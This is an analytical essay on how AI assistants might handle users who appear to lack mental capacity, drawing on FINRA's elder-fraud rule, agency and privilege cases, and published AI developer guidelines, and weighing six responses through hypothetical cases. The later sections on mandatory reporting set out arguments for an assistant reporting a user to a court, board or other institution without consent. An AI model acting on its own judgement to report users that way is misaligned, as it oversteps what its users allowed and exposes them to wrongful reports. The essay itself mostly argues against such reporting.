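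A firm can also pause a payment or a trade under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* if it reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting the customer financially. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. If a man sells his shares because he has forgotten what they are, and nobody is taking advantage of him, the firm can call his contact about his health but cannot use this rule to stop the sale.

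The firm must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and the trusted contact within two business days of pausing a transaction, except anyone it suspects. It must also start an internal review immediately. The pause can last up to 15 business days, or 55 if the review supports the suspicion and the firm has reported it to the authorities. Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal post can authorise a pause. The rule protects firms that pause transactions but does not require them to do so.

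In August, FINRA (2026) announced that it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve holds of up to 145 business days (more than six months) in limited circumstances. It also proposed a ten-day delay for suspected fraud against customers of any age. A trade group had already objected in March to "months-long freezes" and "intrusive data collection", as InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reported. Retired people who rely on their accounts for living expenses might well share these objections.

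In 2024, 42% of investors had named a contact, up from 38% in 2021, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. Just over half had not, but nearly half of that group said they would if asked. If they all did, asking everyone would raise the share to about two-thirds.

### When the person behind an agent loses capacity

In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and can commit that person to a contract or a step in a court case. If the principal loses capacity and the agent does not notice, somebody has to bear any resulting loss.

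In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), Mr Toynbee hired solicitors to defend him in a defamation case, then became insane before the case formally began. Not knowing this, the solicitors accepted the claim and filed a defence. They told the other side when they learned of his condition, but the Court of Appeal still made them pay the other side's costs. Anyone who acts for another person implicitly promises that they have that person's authority, and an agent who lacks it breaks that promise even if entirely innocent.

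In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), the same court had put the loss on the principal, a husband who had led a shopkeeper to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. While he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes. He had to pay for them because nobody had told the shopkeeper about his illness.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, thinks both courts confused an agent's permission to act with an agent's power to bind the principal even without permission. Higgins suggests that, for many ordinary transactions, the power should last until the other party learns of the incapacity, regardless of what the agent knows. *Contracts Made by Agents on Behalf of Principals with Latent Mental Incapacity* (2015) argues instead that an agent who is reasonably unaware of the incapacity can have real authority. English courts still rely on *Yonge*, however. Hill (2026), in *Solicitor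 issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)*, describes an April 2026 decision that cites it for the rule that solicitors who start a case guarantee their authority to do so.

In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust*, the court held that a client's loss of capacity did not end her fee agreement with her solicitors. Diann Blankley suffered brain damage at the trust's hospital and sued. She signed a conditional fee agreement during a period when she had capacity. She lost capacity again in 2007, and the Court of Protection appointed one of the firm's partners to act for her. The case settled for £2.6 million. The trust then refused to pay part of a £372,724 legal bill, arguing that her incapacity had ended the agreement.

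The High Court held in 2014 that a client's incapacity removes a solicitor's authority to act but does not end the contract between them (Mental Health Law Online, *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust*). The authority can return when an appointed deputy gives instructions or the client recovers. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015 that the contract had survived. *Recognising the practicalities in Blankley* (Nash, 2015) quotes Lord Justice Richards as saying that the incapacity had merely caused "a short period of delay".

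An AI assistant is not a legal person, so it cannot legally promise anyone that it has authority to act for a user, and whether its provider could make that promise is an open question. Strict liability like that in *Yonge* gives a solicitor a good reason to talk to the client, but a company with millions of users might respond by screening them all or turning older people away. *Blankley* suggests a better model, in which the assistant stops the affected transactions, keeps the account and its records intact, and resumes when someone with authority gives instructions.

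People can choose in advance who will act for them if they lose capacity. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who granted it loses capacity. A durable power of attorney in the United States, or a lasting power of attorney in England and Wales, continues because the person made the choice while still able to. In England and Wales, an attorney must be an adult or, for property, a trust corporation, so software cannot take the role. A setting such as "if I can't explain a payment over £500, ask my daughter" is not a power of attorney either, so the daughter would get a message but have no right to decide.

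### What developers have published

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be honest with everyone it deals with, including people on the other side of a negotiation, and should almost never lie. This standard applies to what Claude asserts. The claims in a letter in Ruth's name are hers, so the standard does not clearly settle whether Claude may draft "I wrote this without any help" for her to sign. The constitution's separate concern for harm to third parties might settle the question if the letter were going to a court.

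Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should for now basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could be serious. If Claude may not report severe wrongdoing on its own initiative, it would be odd for it to report a confused user who has done nothing wrong.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what a person wants, but they are much poorer evidence if she has forgotten what she is selling. Neither these values nor the constitution's passages on honesty and reporting deal specifically with a user who can no longer understand a decision.

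### Who can read the conversation

When an assistant tells a user "you seem to have forgotten what this case is about," it also creates a record of the remark. U.S. law is still unsettled on whether the other side in a lawsuit can obtain that record.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that its maker's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, and that the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to work on the case. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that same month that the plaintiff did not have to hand over the material. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and the material as work product, meaning material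 prepared for litigation.

The two rulings can partly be reconciled, because a person without a lawyer prepares their own case and can claim work-product protection directly, whereas Heppner had lawyers and worked without their direction. But neither ruling would help the charity trustee much, because her conversations about board papers have nothing to do with litigation. If the charity later sued her, its lawyers might ask for all of those conversations.

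A user who needs the assistant to be frank therefore also has a reason to worry when it is. Developers could reduce the risk by having the assistant explain the point again without speculating in writing about the user's mental capacity. Telling Ruth "The sale means you can't move back" helps her more than a note about possible cognitive impairment, and would look less damaging in court.

### Six possible responses

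The table runs from the least intrusive response to the most intrusive.

| Response | Cost if the doubt is wrong | Effect on disabled users | Protection for people who rely on the principal | Can the user avoid it by switching tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | None | None | None | There is no reason to |
| Raise the doubt with the user | An unwelcome question and another explanation | Small if everyone gets the question | Some, if the user reconsiders | Easily |
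| Refuse to claim that work is unaided, or to answer a test of the person's own ability | Small, since the refusal needs no judgement about capacity | Can silence people who use communication aids, unless the institution has allowed the aid | Good, but only if the institution asks | Yes, if another tool will lie |
| State the help given, with consent | Small, for the same reason | May attract prejudice, and a refusal may look suspicious | Little, because help alone shows little about understanding | The user can simply say no |
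| Alert a contact the user named in advance | A false alarm to a relative and some loss of privacy | Modest if the feature is optional | Depends on what the contact does | Yes, or by removing the contact |
| Report to the institution without consent | An inquiry, and possibly a lost job or a stalled case | Severe | High when the report is right | Yes, and users who fear a report have a strong reason to |

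Error rates matter most for the last two. Most flags from a general dementia screen would be wrong, so it could not justify a report to anyone. Repeated wrong answers about one decision, like Ruth's, are better evidence, but reports based on them could still often be mistaken.

Suppose 10,000 users are about to take a serious step, and 100 of them cannot understand it even with help. After three explanations, 70 of those 100 still answer questions about it wrongly, and the assistant reports everyone who does. If 1% of the other 9,900 also keep answering wrongly, because of a language problem, irritation or a misleading explanation, the assistant would report 99 people who can understand the step and 70 who cannot, so only 41% of its reports would be right. If the figure were 0.1%, it would wrongly report about 10 people, and 88% of its reports would be right. These numbers are made up, and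 nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Without them, a developer cannot know whether most of its assistant's reports would be right.

An assistant that refuses to lie avoids this problem because it does not have to decide whether anyone lacks capacity. It needs to know only that it drafted the letter or that the examiner wanted the person's own answer. It should refuse to supply the content of an answer but still help the person communicate. If a tribunal has let a man with aphasia use a speech app, the app should keep speaking his words but stop suggesting what he might think.

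Alerting a contact the user has named is the most promising of the responses that involve another person, but the contact may misuse the information. For example, a nephew who wants his uncle's savings could take advantage of learning that his uncle is confused. A broker can choose not to alert a contact it suspects, but an assistant may know the nephew only from his uncle's affectionate messages, so it may have no reason to suspect him. Users should be able to name two contacts, choose what each may learn, and see every alert. They should also be able to remove a contact immediately, because a controlling relative may have chosen the contact for them. However, this lets someone who denies having any difficulty remove a good contact.

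Warning the other party in a transaction has legal effects. If Ruth's assistant warned her buyer that she might lack capacity, and she did lack it, she could undo the sale more easily because he would have known. But he would probably buy a different house even if the assistant's doubt was wrong. There seems to be little reason for an assistant to take that risk for her without asking.

### A private letter

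Ruth asks her assistant to write to an old school friend about the move. Her draft says she can always go home if the flat is too small. The assistant can ask whether she meant that and, if she did, explain the sale again. It should not tell the friend, because nobody is assessing Ruth and most people would be appalled if an assistant added a note about their memory to their letters.

If the assistant says nothing to the friend and also corrects the mistake, it removes a sentence that might have prompted the friend to call. For personal letters, the assistant could offer by default to correct only the spelling, so that a friend has a chance to notice such mistakes and the letter still sounds like Ruth. She should be able to have the polished version if she prefers it.

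The letter is no longer purely private if it promises the friend £60,000. In that case, before Ruth sends it, the assistant should check that she knows what share of her savings that is.

### A court hearing

Dennis, a hypothetical litigant, is suing his neighbour over a fence. His AI assistant drafts his papers, and most mornings he asks it what the case is about. He wears an earpiece at the hearing, so the assistant can hear when the judge asks him to say, without help, what he wants the court to do.

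The assistant should tell the litigant that the judge wants his own answer, and then stay quiet. Supplying an answer would defeat the only check the court is making. The judge would not learn about the questions he asked that morning, but would learn whether he can explain his claim, which is more useful. The questions matter little if he can explain it. Otherwise, the judge will know to look further.

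The assistant can do more before the hearing, when it could offer Dennis a short note for the court, such as "I use AI to prepare my documents and I have trouble remembering the details. Please give me extra time." Dennis should approve the wording and decide whether to send it. The court would learn from the note which adjustments he needs, which it could not learn from a ticked box disclosing only that he used AI. If Dennis has named his brother as a contact, his brother might also come to the hearing.

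A secret report to the court would be hard to justify. It might put his claim on hold for months, as doubts about TLA's capacity did, and the neighbour's lawyers would probably see it. The argument for disclosure is stronger if the court plans to decide the case on paper, because then no judge will speak to him. But a telephone call from the court to every self-represented party would address that problem better than reports from AI assistants, which only some of them use.

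### A trustee's vote

A charity trustee asks her assistant four times in one week what the charity owns. After three explanations, she still thinks families will be able to use the hall once it is sold. She will vote on the sale at the next meeting, and the money belongs to the charity.

The assistant should tell her plainly what she has misunderstood and suggest that she ask the chair for more time or a simpler paper. She could also abstain. If she still wants to vote, the assistant can continue to explain the proposal but should stop suggesting what to say and how to vote. Those suggestions make her look well informed, so without them the board can notice much of what they would have hidden, and the assistant doesn't have to tell anyone about her.

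The assistant should warn the trustee well before the meeting that it will withhold some prompts, because falling silent halfway through would humiliate her. If the assistant is mistaken and she does understand the sale, the harm is tolerable, since she loses some prompts for one evening and can still speak for herself. If she has trouble speaking, the assistant should keep helping her express points that she has supplied.

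This may not be enough, because she could say very little, vote with the majority and attract no attention. On a board of seven, her vote would decide the sale only if the split were four to three. The argument for telling the board without her consent is strongest then, since the people who stand to lose did not choose her assistant and have no say over its settings.

A board can get most of that benefit with consent. It could agree that any trustee who uses an AI assistant for board business will name a fellow trustee as a contact, and that the assistant may send the contact one sentence: "She may need more time on item 4." The rule would apply to every trustee, and the message would contain no diagnosis or extracts from conversations. Consent is not entirely free when it is a condition of serving on the board, so a trustee who dislikes the rule should be able to go through the papers with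 a colleague instead.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can argue that people who live alone may have nobody else to notice a decline. Optional features would miss many of them, as the brokers' trusted-contact option does. The harm can also be permanent. For example, a charity cannot recover a hall it sold to an honest buyer just because one trustee was confused.

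Human helpers sometimes have such a duty too: an Irish co-decision-maker must report when the other person can no longer decide even with help. A supporter might add that a company that earns money by making its customers look capable should not be free to ignore strong evidence that one of them is not. A narrow law could require reports only about roles that affect other people, and only after repeated failures on a specific decision and a review by a trained person.

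Opponents have a good answer to the Irish comparison. In Ireland, the person agrees to the arrangement and knows the co-decision-maker, who also knows them well. The report goes to a public official who supervises the agreement, not to an employer or an opponent in court. A chatbot company would be reporting strangers to institutions with power over them, based on typed messages.

The more serious objection is that a reporting law would deter disabled people from using AI assistants. Fear of exposure already keeps some workers from using helpful tools, and the law would give every disabled user the same fear, including the great majority who can make their own decisions. In the ABA Journal's *model rules changes aim to help avoid ableism*, Cogan, a lawyer at Disability Rights California, describes "a continual stigma" about whether disabled people can decide for themselves. A wrong report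 would add to that stigma. People who stopped using an assistant would also lose the patient explanations that might have enabled them to decide.

Users with a reasonably good computer could quite easily switch to a freely downloadable model that sends no reports. Switching takes some skill, so a reporting law would mostly reach people who did not know about the law or could not manage the change. That group may include many of the people the law is meant to find, which counts somewhat in its favour. But a son who is quietly running his mother's affairs through her assistant would know which tool to install to avoid being reported.

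The narrow version of the law also needs more surveillance than it appears to. To notice repeated failures on a trustee's vote, the provider has to know that she is a trustee, follow her conversations over weeks and keep them for a reviewer. A provider fined for missed reports but not penalized for mistaken ones would report too often.

The case against is stronger on present evidence. Good data on error rates could change that for a few roles, such as a professional trustee managing pensions, if the law also gave the person a chance to respond before anyone informed the institution. A safe harbour like the brokers' rule would be a more cautious first step. It would protect a provider that paused a transaction or rang a named contact in good faith, without requiring it to do either.

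### User, provider or institution

Giving the user the duty to disclose respects privacy best, because the person decides what to say. But it fails in the cases that matter most, since someone who has forgotten what the charity owns may not realise there is anything to disclose. It is fair to expect users to answer truthfully when an institution asks about help and, like Colin, to report safety tasks they can no longer do alone. Punishing someone for not noticing their own decline would be cruel and pointless.

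Providers are few, easy for a regulator to find, and in control of the software. They could reasonably be required to stop their assistants from falsely claiming that work is unaided, to block answers during tests that exclude the assistant, and to give users an easy way to name a contact. They could also have to offer a mode that explains without recommending. A regulator can check all of this by testing the software, without reading anyone's conversations. Providers are badly placed to judge whether someone is fit for a role, because they know little about what a trustee, a litigant or a pharmacist has to be able to do.

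The institution does know, already has the power to act, and can hear an appeal if it gets the decision wrong, so it should have the main duty to check. The usual objection is that checking takes too many resources. That is a real problem for a court with thousands of litigants, but a weak objection for a board of seven, whose chair only has to ask each trustee about the sale.
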